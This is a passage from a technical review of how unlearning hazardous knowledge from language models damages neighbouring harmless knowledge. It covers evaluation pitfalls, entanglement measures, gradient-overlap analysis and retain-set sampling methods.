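Some of the questions the models could no longer answer are ordinary. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here" over and over. The RMU model produced word salad in response to two questions whose answers a hospital would want: how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, and what the limits of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance are. The LLMU model's failures were sometimes more fluent. When asked about the best way to lose weight, it wrote about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in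 Cuba.

Ko and colleagues' description of the searched prompts as covering broader topics, unrelated to the removed material, fits the three gradient-based methods much better than RMU. The searched prompts for the gradient-based methods ranged over cooking, history, entertainment and mythical creatures. When the researchers had a language model sort the questions by topic, RMU's fell under headings such as vaccine development, viral diagnostics and viral genetics. The search had started from hundreds of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, so it could have found failures in distant subjects. It ended up with questions about viruses instead, which suggests that RMU's worst failures lie close to its target, as the 2024 subject scores also suggest.

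### How common the failures are

The searched set included only questions that the unlearned model had already failed, so the 98.7% figure means that the model nearly always failed them again. This shows that such questions exist and that an automated search can find dozens of them, but it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter one.

In one of the paper's own checks, the researchers stopped LLMU after 400 training steps. The model still gave harmful answers to 54% of the forget prompts and scored 7.16 on the adjacent prompts, barely below the original 7.26. Yet the search found questions on which this model averaged only 1.7. Because the search finds almost total failure even in a lightly changed model, it can't measure how badly unlearning has damaged a model.

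The adjacent prompts give a better estimate of how often the model fails, because the researchers created them without reference to how the unlearned model behaved. With 105 questions, sampling error alone gives the 45.7% figure a margin of roughly 10 points either way. The figure also covers only questions that a language model wrote about terms from hazardous papers, and only the tenth of those that passed the filter. The model would presumably fail less often on a doctor's questions about viral disease than on these borderline ones, and it would hardly ever fail on a historian's questions.

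The grader is also a language model and could in principle be biased against the unlearned model's style. To check, Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment with three graders and three random seeds, this time updating all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. The graders gave the lowest score to 21–24% of the answers to adjacent prompts and 58–61% of the answers to searched prompts. All three graders are OpenAI models and may share some biases, but telling gibberish from a coherent answer doesn't require subtle judgement.

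This repetition also produced much less damage than the original LLMU run, where 38.5% of adjacent prompts scored 1. The damage varied widely, with a mean score after unlearning of 5.24 and a standard deviation of 2.05. The paper reports a statistically significant drop (p = 0.016), but this value matches a test that treats nine evaluations of only three unlearned models as independent. The evidence is considerably weaker when the sample is counted as three models.

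All of these results come from small models released in 2023, so they may not hold for larger ones.

### Attempts to repair the holes

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the questions it can no longer answer. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model in two ways: ordinary fine-tuning on the adjacent and searched prompts, and training the model to match the original model's predictions on those prompts. They then searched for holes again and measured a harm score, the share of the 50 harmful requests in the forget set that the model answered usefully.

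| LLMU model | Harm score | Adjacent prompts, mean score | Searched prompts used in the repair | Newly searched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.00 | 3.5 | 1.1 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 0.10 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| After matching the original | 0.90 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 2.3 |

Both repairs brought the adjacent prompts back to about their original quality, but this is expected because the model had just trained on those questions. Fine-tuning brought back 5 of the 50 harmful answers. Matching the original model brought back 45, even though it used only harmless questions. LLMU had therefore hidden most of the harmful knowledge rather than erased it, and the same mechanism seems to have hidden harmless answers too.

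The second approach was to add the holes to the retain set and repeat the unlearning from the original model. The researchers kept the retain set at 817 examples: 600 searched prompts, 100 adjacent prompts and 117 questions from TruthfulQA. This benchmark of common misconceptions had previously made up the whole retain set. They repeated the process three times, adding questions from a new search each time, and stopped each run once the harm score reached zero.

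The share of adjacent prompts scoring 1 fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after the first round, then rose to 65.2% and fell to 27.6%. The 8.1% figure makes the method look better than it is, because 100 of the 161 test questions were in the retain set by then. The mean score on the 600 prompts in the retain set that had been found by search rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. After every round, a new search found more failures, and between 87% and 95% of the new prompts scored 1.

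Ko and colleagues conclude that closing some holes opens others. The searched prompts are weak evidence for this, because the earlier searches had collected only a sample and the apparently new holes may have been there all along. The second round of repair is better evidence, because it left the model worse on the adjacent prompts than it had been before any repair, even though the retain set included many of them.

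### Harmless questions that contain forget-set words

A question unrelated to the removed domain can still contain a term from it. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget texts. An algebra question might then have three numbers and "SARS-CoV-2" as its options. The researchers excluded 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because "SARS-CoV-2" might have become a correct answer. The right option stayed in place, so the change should not have made any question harder.

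Having one implausible answer option generally made the questions easier for the original Zephyr-7B, since the model could rule that option out. The RMU version's accuracy fell by 28% overall and by nearly 30% in college biology. These figures are apparently percentage points, because the paper describes the results as near random. A variant of RMU with extra training to resist attempts to restore the removed knowledge did even worse, scoring below chance in every category tested.

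Later experiments confirmed the effect but found a smaller one. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, used the same virus name, while Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, a benchmark for questions in which forget and retain material overlap, drew a random term from a list of forget-set keywords. These are the MMLU scores on Zephyr-7B before and after the replacement:

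| Model | "SARS-CoV-2" (Dang and colleagues) | Random keyword (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.4 → 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 → 47.3 | 61.0 → 49.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 → 43.3 | – |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 55.8 → 29.4 | 57.6 → 59.5 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 57.8 → 58.5 |
| SCRUB | – | 59.6 → 60.2 |

In both studies, one irrelevant word made models trained with RMU lose about 30% of their above-chance accuracy. On the ordinary MMLU average, RMU had seemed to lower accuracy by less than 2 points.

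The two studies got opposite results for NPO, which, like NPOGD, trains the model to avoid the forget texts. Hu and colleagues found it robust and suggest that training had made the forget-set words improbable, so the model was even less likely to choose the option that contained one. Dang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell almost to chance, as it did for several related methods. The choice of word cannot easily explain the disagreement, because RMU lost similar amounts in both studies. It seems more likely that the two groups trained their NPO models differently. If so, a developer could not assume that either result would hold for its own model.

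With RMU, the cause is probably that the model distorts activations at "SARS-CoV-2" as it does in forget texts, even when the term is only a decoy in an algebra question. Attention in later layers can then carry that distortion to the position where the model produces its answer.

Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. With RMU nobody intends the trigger, but every frequent word in the forget set can become one. They model the word's effect as a small random shift ε in the activations at one layer. If J describes how sensitive the model's next-token scores are to those activations, then

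change in scores ≈ J · ε

A larger shift makes the scores more random and a wrong answer more likely. According to the analysis, RMU models should become more fragile as the developer lengthens the target vector. Accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall when the group increased RMU's length setting, c, or β in Adaptive RMU. Developers also lengthen the target to make the removal more thorough, so a stronger removal may lower accuracy more on questions like these even if the ordinary MMLU score hardly changes.

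The same group reduced the problem by adding a little random noise to the activations that RMU tries to preserve on retain texts. The noise raised RMU's score on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3%, and Adaptive RMU's from 43.3% to 56.6%. Ordinary MMLU scores barely changed, and WMDP accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. However, models trained with noise recovered the removed knowledge faster when fine-tuned on a few forget texts.

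### Questions that mix the two kinds of knowledge

Users also ask about several things at once. Thaker and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, by combining two questions in one prompt, the first asking for the name of an author in the forget set and the second for the name of an author in the retain set. They could compare the results with those of a model retrained without the forget set. In the example they print, the retrained model invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, as an unlearned model should.

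When a prompt paired a forget-set question with a retain question, a model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and corrupts them before they reach the model. Its classifier labeled the whole prompt harmless, so the model answered both questions and revealed the author it was supposed to conceal. Both methods had done well on retain questions asked alone. The pairing barely affected a model trained with plain gradient ascent, but its answers were already worse.

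Hu and colleagues extended the test to hazardous biology and chemistry. They removed the answer options from WMDP questions, rewrote them to stand alone, and joined each to a college-level question, such as one asking for Euler's theorem in number theory. They then measured how much of the original model's answer to the college question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply. Across five unlearning methods, which did not include RMU, the share was between 0.19 and 0.33 when they asked the college question alone and between 0.03 and 0.10 when they joined it to a hazardous one.

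Some of this fall probably comes from the measure. A reply to two questions has less room for each, and in the paper's example, even the original model's statement of Euler's theorem was different in the joined version. The results table has no score for the original model on joined questions, so readers cannot subtract this effect. Hu and colleagues call their measures for joined questions far from perfect. The TOFU comparison with a retrained model is better evidence that the failures come from unlearning.

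Questions that cannot be split into two parts are more natural. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions comparing things in *Harry Potter* with things in *The Lord of the Rings* and tested them on models that had unlearned only *Harry Potter*. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it still contained correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Over 80% of answers scored below 3. The original 7-billion-weight model was also unreliable on these questions (one answer stated that the One Ring is not a physical object), so unlearning does not account for all of the low scores.

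Their medical example is a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a common medicine and a possible weapon. Whether a poor answer counts as damage again depends on where the developer drew the boundary of the removed domain.

### What a damage test must contain

Few published evaluations would catch these failures. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. Any method that can tell the two sets apart can do well on such a test, even if the difference it detects has nothing to do with the subject. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college", which the testing software included in an introductory phrase before many MMLU questions but not before WMDP questions. When the researchers removed that phrase, the classifier's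 accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

A sound test therefore needs harmless questions on subjects close to the target, in more than one format, including some that the model must answer in its own words. The developer should report results for each subject separately and should not use the questions in the retain set or to tune the method. In the knowledge-holes study, for example, all three gradient-based methods appeared to improve on TruthfulQA, very likely because its questions were their retain set.

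The test also needs two sets of questions. To estimate how often users will encounter failures, the developer should choose in advance a sample that resembles users' real questions. To find the worst failures, the developer should search for harmless questions that the finished model answers badly, and repeat the search after every repair, because a repaired model usually passes on the questions used to repair it. Running the same search on the original model would help interpret the results, since any model of this size probably answers some harmless questions badly.

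Some of the questions should contain words from the forget set or combine harmless and removed material. The original model has to answer the same altered questions, as Zephyr did in the virus-name test. Otherwise the developer can't separate the effect of unlearning from the effect of the odd questions.

Damage also depends on how far the removal has gone. In the knowledge-holes study, after 600 steps of LLMU the model still gave harmful answers to 2 of the 50 forget prompts (4%) and scored 7.0 on adjacent prompts. By step 740 it gave no harmful answers, and its score had dropped to 3.4. Almost all the measured damage occurred between these two steps. A single pair of scores would not show this, so a test should report damage at several levels of forgetting. It should also cover several training runs, because results differed widely across the three LLMU seeds.

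Where retraining is practical, a reference model retrained without the removed domain should answer every question too. To make this comparison possible, Thaker and colleagues recommend developing methods on knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, but subjects such as virology would still lack a clean measure of collateral loss.

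## Why neighbouring knowledge is damaged

Removing bioweapons virology from a model also damages its knowledge of medical virology, while leaving its knowledge of contract law mostly intact. The usual explanation is that the model uses many of the same weights and activations for both kinds of virology, so an update that damages one also damages the other. Fairly simple calculus shows how this can happen, but it is harder to show that this overlap accounts for the measured damage, because the forget set, the retain set and the length of training could all produce a similar pattern.

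### How an update on one text changes another

Gradient ascent is the simplest removal method, since it moves the weights in whichever direction raises the prediction loss on the forget texts. Let L_f be that loss, L_r the prediction loss on texts to keep, and g_f and g_r the gradients of the two losses. A step of size η adds η·g_f to the weights. If the step is small, each loss changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

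change in L_f ≈ η (g_f · g_f) = η |g_f|²

change in L_r ≈ η (g_f · g_r)

Here |g_f| is the length of the vector g_f. Dividing the second line by the first gives the price of forgetting:

damage per unit of forgetting ≈ (g_f · g_r) / |g_f|² = cos(g_f, g_r) × |g_r| / |g_f|

Suppose all the gradients have the same length, and the forget gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the gradient for medical virology and 0.1 with the gradient for contract law. Raising the forget loss by 0.4 then raises the loss on medical virology by 0.32 and on contract law by 0.04. The model typically gives the correct next token 33% less probability on the forget texts, 27% less on medical virology and 4% less on contract law. If the cosine were negative, the update would improve the retained subject.

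The step size η cancels out of the ratio, so as long as the approximation holds, smaller steps reduce the damage only by reducing the forgetting too.

Similar representations tend to produce similar gradients. Within one layer, the gradient for a table of weights is the product of two vectors, the activations a coming into the layer and an error signal δ coming back from the output. For one token from each text, the overlap between the gradients is therefore

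(a_f · a_r) × (δ_f · δ_r)

If a model represents two passages about influenza almost identically, the first factor is large. The gradients can still be unrelated if the error signals point in different directions, so shared representations make damage likely but don't guarantee it.

The approximation breaks down in several situations. Training usually ends when further steps barely lower the loss, so for a broad collection of retain texts g_r may be close to zero. The formula would then predict almost no damage. In that case the next term of the expansion matters more:

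change in L_r ≈ η (g_f · g_r) + ½ η² (g_f · H_r g_f)

H_r, the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, measures how sharply that loss curves. If the gradients have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.1 and η = 0.4, the first term is 0.04. If the curvature along g_f is 1, the second term adds 0.08, which triples the damage to 0.12. The second term grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and splitting the same movement into smaller steps does not reduce it.

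In practice, removal also takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and both gradients change along the way. The weights may not move along g_f, because common optimizers rescale the step for each weight and RMU follows the gradient of a loss on activations. The dot product of g_r with the actual movement still gives the first-order damage, but the cosine between g_f and g_r no longer does.

Dolgova and Stich worked out a case where no approximation of this kind is necessary. They fitted a linear regression, deleted one example x_f, and took several steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. For a retained example x_q, the expected loss in excess of a retrained model's is, apart from a term that vanishes as the dataset grows,

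excess loss = (x_q · x_f)² × c × σ²

where σ² is the noise in the data and c depends on the deleted example, the step size and the number of steps. The similarity appears squared because the first-order effects are about as likely to help a retained example as to hurt it, and roughly cancel on average. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 therefore lead to damage in a ratio of 64 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 in the first-order formula. A language model is far from a linear regression, but the result suggests that damage could fall off with distance faster than the cosine does.

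### Measuring entanglement

Entanglement is the degree to which two domains share representations, pathways or parameters. Researchers mostly measure the first of these, because they can read representations directly from the model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score that later work calls the Variance Entanglement Score (VES):

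VES = (V_r + V_f) / ½(|μ_r − μ|² + |μ_f − μ|²)

V_r is the average squared distance of the retain representations from their mean μ_r. V_f and μ_f are the same quantities for the forget set, and μ is the mean of both sets together. A high score means each set is widely spread compared with the gap between them.

For example, suppose both sets are the same size and V_r = V_f = 1. If their means are 2 apart, each lies 1 from the overall mean, so the denominator is 1 and the score is 2. If the means are 0.2 apart, the denominator falls to 0.01 and the score rises to 200.

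Zhao and colleagues applied the score to image classifiers. They sorted the training images by the distance of their representations from the overall mean and took 3,000 images from different parts of the list as alternative forget sets. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the three sets had average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They unlearned each set with several algorithms and compared each resulting model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test images with that of a retrained model. Every algorithm did worse on the highly entangled set than on the less entangled one.

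Methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forget images did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because a model taught to call a forgotten image a frog will also call a retained image a frog if the two have almost the same representation.

This evidence is indirect, because changing the forget set changes more than entanglement. Images near the middle of the representation space may also be more typical, or the model may have memorized them less, and the same study found that memorization affects how hard unlearning is. A cleaner experiment would keep the texts and the algorithm the same and change only how far the model separates the two domains.

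### Six models with different degrees of separation

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models of 254 million weights each on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget domain was every article that Wikipedia's own classifier labels as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. The adjacent domain was articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The retain domain was everything else, from geography to the sciences less related to biology.

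To vary the separation, Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), which confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small set of weights. They used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the six models' training steps, and trained normally for any steps before that. SGTM was designed to let a developer delete the biology weights later, but the researchers left them in place and applied ordinary unlearning methods, without using any information about where the biology knowledge was stored.

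They first checked that the models really differed. For each pair of domains, they sampled 1,024 blocks of article text, averaged the final-layer activations over each block and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. They compared the two clouds of vectors using three measures:

- VES, where a lower score means better separation.
- Maximum mean discrepancy, which maps both clouds into a space that captures more of their shape and measures the squared distance between their means there.
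- The sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one cloud into the other.

The last two measures are useful because VES depends heavily on the means, and two clouds can have the same mean but quite different shapes. All three measures showed biology moving away from both other domains as the share of SGTM training grew. On a logarithmic scale, biology separated from the adjacent articles about two-thirds as much as from the retain articles. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the suite is closer to two groups of three models than to six evenly spaced ones. The adjacent and retain domains also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much, probably because articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

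The researchers then removed biology from each model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, pushing hardest on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training normally on retain texts. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on retain texts while rewarding the model for moving its weights away from their original values:

total loss = retain loss − λ × distance from the original weights

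The third method was RMU. Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. They stopped a run once the biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without any biology articles, because they regard any further increase as general degradation.

They compared the models when each one's biology loss had risen 0.4 above its starting value. The table shows how much more loss the most entangled model had than the best-separated ones.

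| Method | Retain articles | Adjacent articles |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error bars | same direction, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear order |

For WGA, this means that whatever SGTM changed had caused about three-quarters of the damage to retain articles in the ordinary model. For WDR, the share is less than a quarter, possibly because WDR never trains on the forget texts. It has no forget gradient to overlap with anything, and biology knowledge fades mainly because nothing protects it.

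RMU's fourfold difference means less because RMU affected the retain loss about a hundred times less than WDR did. The model with 20% SGTM training also did about as well under RMU as the best-separated group, although its scores on the measures put it among the entangled models.

Performance fell more on the adjacent articles than on the retain articles, as expected given how close the adjacent articles are to biology. None of the three methods trained on the adjacent articles, so they also had no direct protection. RMU's adjacent results overlapped so much that Wybitul and colleagues could not rank the models. They reasonably allow that an order may exist but could not be detected at such small losses.

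Their main caveat is that they could not change entanglement alone. They altered the training procedure, which may also have changed other properties of the models, such as how concentrated the biology knowledge was. SGTM pushes biology into one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer, so the better-separated models probably also stored biology in fewer places. The experiment does not show whether lower entanglement or greater concentration reduced the collateral loss.

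The experiment also has only one model at each level of SGTM training. The five seeds repeat the unlearning but not the pretraining, so the error bars don't include chance differences between the six models. The models are also more than a hundred times smaller than Yi-34B, and the researchers measured prediction loss, not answers to questions. Still, the same texts and algorithms caused different amounts of damage in different models, which is the best available evidence that the damage depends on how the model organizes its knowledge.

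### How damage changes with distance

If overlap causes the damage, the model should lose more knowledge of subjects closer to the target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this for hazardous biology in *RippleBench*. They used a language model to reduce the WMDP biology questions to 584 topics, such as anthrax, and retrieved the thousand nearest Wikipedia articles for each. The same language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, producing 352,961 distinct questions.

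The ten articles nearest to Influenza B virus include other influenza viruses. Rhinoviruses rank between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Articles beyond the 500th are generally unrelated, such as "Lists of films".

The researchers applied these questions to versions of Llama-3-8B that another group had produced with eight unlearning methods. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target and less further away, but still caused some loss on distant topics. With some methods, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while two others (gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering) caused steep losses at every distance.

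An earlier result supports this. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of fictional authors, used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of them. This method raises the loss on forget texts and lowers it on retain texts. Scores, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, dropped sharply on both the forgotten authors and the other fictional authors. Although the retain set covered the other fictional authors, scores on them dropped more than scores on real authors.

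Both studies measure closeness by subject matter. Rinberg and colleagues used a separate model to compare Wikipedia articles, but two topics can be close in an encyclopedia without sharing much inside Llama. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, instead measured how far each retain example lay from the forget set in the model's representation space. Unlearning changed the model's answers more on the closer examples. Distances measured before unlearning were enough to show this, because unlearning changed the average distance by only 1.1%.

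Dolgova and Stich compared every unlearned model with a retrained one, so they can separate collateral loss from unavoidable loss. They tested only image classifiers: one for handwritten digits, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a small vision transformer on photographs of house numbers. When they removed the digit 9, the digits with the closest representations to it lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

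In the CIFAR-100 experiment, they deleted half of the training pictures of couches. These are the results for gradient ascent:

| Pictures | Retrained model | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| All retained training pictures | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Retained training pictures of couches | 99.7% | 66.6% |
| New pictures of couches | 49.6% | 31.0% |

The overall figure fell by 1.3 points, but the figure for the nearest neighbours fell by 33. The absence of the deleted couches cannot explain the difference, because the retrained model never saw them either.

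RippleBench reports that accuracy fell far more on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods suppress particular phrasings and leave most of the underlying concept alone. This may be partly right, but RMU, at least, trains on papers and not on the WMDP questions, so it cannot simply have learned to fail them. The WMDP questions may also require more specialized knowledge than questions written from encyclopedia articles. On an easier subset of the encyclopedia questions, crowd workers without biology training answered 48% correctly without seeing the facts, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. A model could likewise lose a good deal of knowledge and still answer some of them correctly.

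Rinberg and colleagues also found nearly identical damage curves across model families when they tested the method ELM on four families and RMU on two. They concluded that the curve depends more on the method than on the model. Wybitul and colleagues, however, found large differences between models under the same method. Both results can hold if ordinary pretraining leaves knowledge similarly entangled in most models, since all four of Rinberg's families were trained in the usual way and only Wybitul's models were specially trained to keep biology separate. The similarity Rinberg found is harder to reconcile with the results of Lee, Han and Yun, in which RMU lowered general knowledge scores by about 7 points in some recent models and about 20 in others.

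Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied the related question of whether well-connected facts are harder to forget. Their results concern the forgotten facts, not damage to neighbouring ones. They drew one network of people, places and objects that appear together in the *Harry Potter* books and another for United States senators. A question's entanglement score is higher when it names more entities and when they are closer to the central figures. Each mention of a central figure adds 1, and this amount is multiplied by 0.85 for every link away from one, so a question naming Harry and someone two links from him scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

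The four original models, which had 2.7 to 13 billion weights, were more likely to answer higher-scoring questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then unlearned the material in two ways. One method trained the model to continue forget-set prompts with generic text, and the correlation stayed positive but fell to 0.16 to 0.33. The other combined gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retain texts, and the correlation turned negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, meaning the models were now less likely to answer correctly about better-connected facts.

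The gradient formula would predict this reversal if connected facts share weights. Each step against one fact also damages the others in the forget set, so a fact with many neighbours there is damaged by the steps against all of them. The researchers also reworded questions to raise or lower their scores, and recall moved in the expected direction under both methods. They call this causal evidence, but rewording a question to name another character also changes the clues it contains, so the test shows more about prompts than about how the model stores facts.

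### Harmless forget texts, undefended neighbours and large steps

A forget set can damage neighbouring knowledge even in a model with no entanglement at all, if some of its text is harmless. Suppose that hazardous and harmless virology have perpendicular gradients of length 1, so that training on one has no first-order effect on the other. If a share s of the forget gradient comes from harmless sentences, one step raises the hazardous loss by η(1 − s) and the harmless loss by ηs. The damage per unit of useful forgetting is then

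s / (1 − s)

This is 0.25 with 20% harmless text and 1 with 50%. Ko and colleagues noted that the biology papers used in RMU contain a lot of ordinary biology, so harmless text may account for a substantial part of the virology loss on real models.

The direct test would be to take the harmless passages out of the forget set and repeat the removal on the same model. None of these studies did this, although Xu and colleagues tried something similar with single words. In an answer such as "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title needs to be forgotten, and their method concentrates the training signal on such words. On Llama-3-8B, this improved forgetting with both training algorithms they tried. The retention score rose by 2.5 points with one and fell by 1.5 with the other, so narrowing the target did not reliably protect neighbouring knowledge.

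Adding retain texts changes the update from the forget gradient g_f to g_f − λg_r, which protects a neighbouring subject only as far as the retain gradient g_r resembles that subject's own gradient. For example, if the retain set is general Wikipedia articles, its gradient might have a cosine of 0.1 with both the forget gradient and the gradient for medical virology, while those two have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. If all three gradients have length 1 and λ = 1, a step of size η raises the forget loss by 0.9η and the loss on medical virology by 0.7η, only slightly less than the 0.8η without a retain set.

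If the developer instead uses retain texts that have a cosine of 0.9 with medical virology and 0.8 with the forget texts, the loss on medical virology falls by 0.1η. The forget loss rises by only 0.2η, because the two parts of the update nearly cancel. Protecting a neighbour therefore works, but it slows the removal when the neighbour is entangled with the target. A neighbour that has a cosine of zero with the forget texts needs no protection. A lack of protection is therefore mainly a condition that makes entanglement more harmful, rather than a competing explanation for the damage.

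To test whether better protection reduces the damage, Xu and colleagues sampled retain examples near the forget set more often, keeping the model and the forget set the same. The score on neighbouring knowledge rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with the other, while forgetting hardly changed. The original model had scored 87.6, so the change recovered only about a quarter of the loss in each case. Sampling nearby examples even more often might recover more, but the result suggests that leaving neighbouring knowledge unprotected contributes to the damage but probably doesn't cause most of it.

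Dolgova and Stich's analysis gives one reason why even a very thorough retain set may not be enough. They considered a simple classifier trained on random labels for the forget examples and on every retained example. In the limit, its average predictions on the retained examples match those of a retrained model. Its average predictions can still be wrong on a new example that partly resembles the forget set, because the retained examples do not determine how the model should handle the part that resembles the forget set. A hospital will ask new questions, and some will resemble the forget texts more than anything in the retain set.

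The third possible cause is excessive training. In the linear-regression case, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η|x_f|², so the steps keep growing. With |x_f| = 1 and η = 0.05, the error grows 2.6-fold in 10 steps and 6.7-fold in 20. By the same equations, the excess loss on a neighbour is about 13 times as large after 20 steps as after 10. Most of this increase is matched by an increase in the forget loss, but a developer gains nothing from raising that loss far beyond a retrained model's.

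The late damage in Ko and colleagues' LLMU run suggests that damage in language models depends similarly on the stopping point. In RippleBench, RMU's accuracy near and far from the target fell steadily over eight checkpoints, while ELM's fell quickly and then partly recovered. These results show that stopping at the wrong time adds damage, but neither experiment varied only the step size.

None of the three causes can easily explain the differences between Wybitul's six models. All six had the same forget set, which included plenty of harmless biology, and the same retain set, which did not protect medicine or chemistry. The researchers compared the models at an equal rise in forget loss, and for RMU they tried learning rates that differed by a factor of 512. If oversized steps or poor stopping were the only causes, the entangled and separated models should have done about equally well once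 the settings suited them.

These causes may still explain a large part of the damage that all six models had in common, and of the virology losses in the 2024 experiments, because holding them constant does not show that their effects are small. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require a single experiment that varies the forget set, the retain set and the model's entanglement.

### Whether it helps to know where knowledge is stored

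One approach, called localization, is to find the weights that hold the hazardous knowledge and change only those. However, a domain can occupy a small, well-mapped set of weights and still be entangled with another domain, because the two can share all of those weights.

Wybitul and colleagues describe localization as the better tested of the two ideas. The controlled studies they cite include one by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) on whether localization informs unlearning, and *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), in which Guo and colleagues try to make removal more robust by locating the mechanisms involved. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that, in this line of work, successful unlearning was not causally related to targeting the weights that localization techniques had picked out. The same held for model editing, which changes single facts.

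This could mean that location matters little or that the techniques identify the wrong weights. Comparing the techniques with each other does not settle the question, because two can agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* instead trains a piece of knowledge into weights chosen in advance, so that researchers can compare a removal method's changes with the known location.

Other evidence makes the negative finding believable. Hochman and colleagues found alternative retrieval routes, which would help to explain it. In Wybitul's experiment, WGA did about a quarter as much damage to the better-separated models, even though it had no information about where biology was stored. Knowing exactly where knowledge is stored would be of limited use in a model that keeps hazardous and medical virology in the same weights, because both subjects need those weights.

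## Methods that try to spare neighbouring knowledge after training

Locating the right weights is not enough to protect knowledge of medical virology, so researchers have also tried choosing different texts to protect, restricting the directions in which the weights can move, training only some components, and changing the activations while the model runs instead of changing the weights. Few evaluations of these methods measure adjacent knowledge directly.

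### Which texts to protect

RMU worked better with Wikipedia text as the retain set than with the general biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected, or with their GitHub passages on topics such as databases, operating systems and web development. Their explanation is that text close to the removed domain teaches the model again what RMU is meant to remove. Putting medical virology in the retain set, which is the obvious way to save it, may therefore weaken the removal.

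RMU is especially prone to this conflict. If a hazardous paper and a harmless one produce nearly the same activations, updating three layers of weights can't easily move the hazardous paper's activations far away without also moving the harmless one's.

However, the subject-specific sets had gaps in the areas with the worst damage. The keyword filter on the biology papers probably removed a lot of ordinary virology, and none of the search terms for the computing set concerned security. The result therefore doesn't show that protecting medical virology or defensive security directly would fail. Li and colleagues encourage others to use these sets to make unlearning more precise.

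Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave nearby retain examples more weight. Their method, adaptive neighbourhood sampling, ranks the examples from nearest to furthest from the forget set and draws each one during training with a probability proportional to

w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / n)

where n is the number of examples that count as nearby and β sets how strongly the method favours them. Suppose there are 1,000 retain examples, with n = 200 and β = 4. The nearest example has a weight of about 5, the 100th a weight of 3, and everything from the 200th onwards a weight of 1. The nearest fifth of the examples would then supply about 43% of the draws.

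This recovered about a quarter of the lost neighbouring knowledge while the overall forgetting score hardly changed, but the separate parts of that score are less reassuring. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, so a successful removal lowers the first three and leaves the last one high.

| Training algorithm and sampling | Fill-in-the-blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
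|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform | 27.6 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, weighted | 25.1 | 13.5 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform | 20.8 | 14.0 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, weighted | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

With both algorithms, prompts designed to draw out the forgotten facts worked better after weighted sampling, by 5.7 and 2.5 points. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but they fit Li and colleagues' suspicion that rehearsing nearby material brings back some of the target knowledge.

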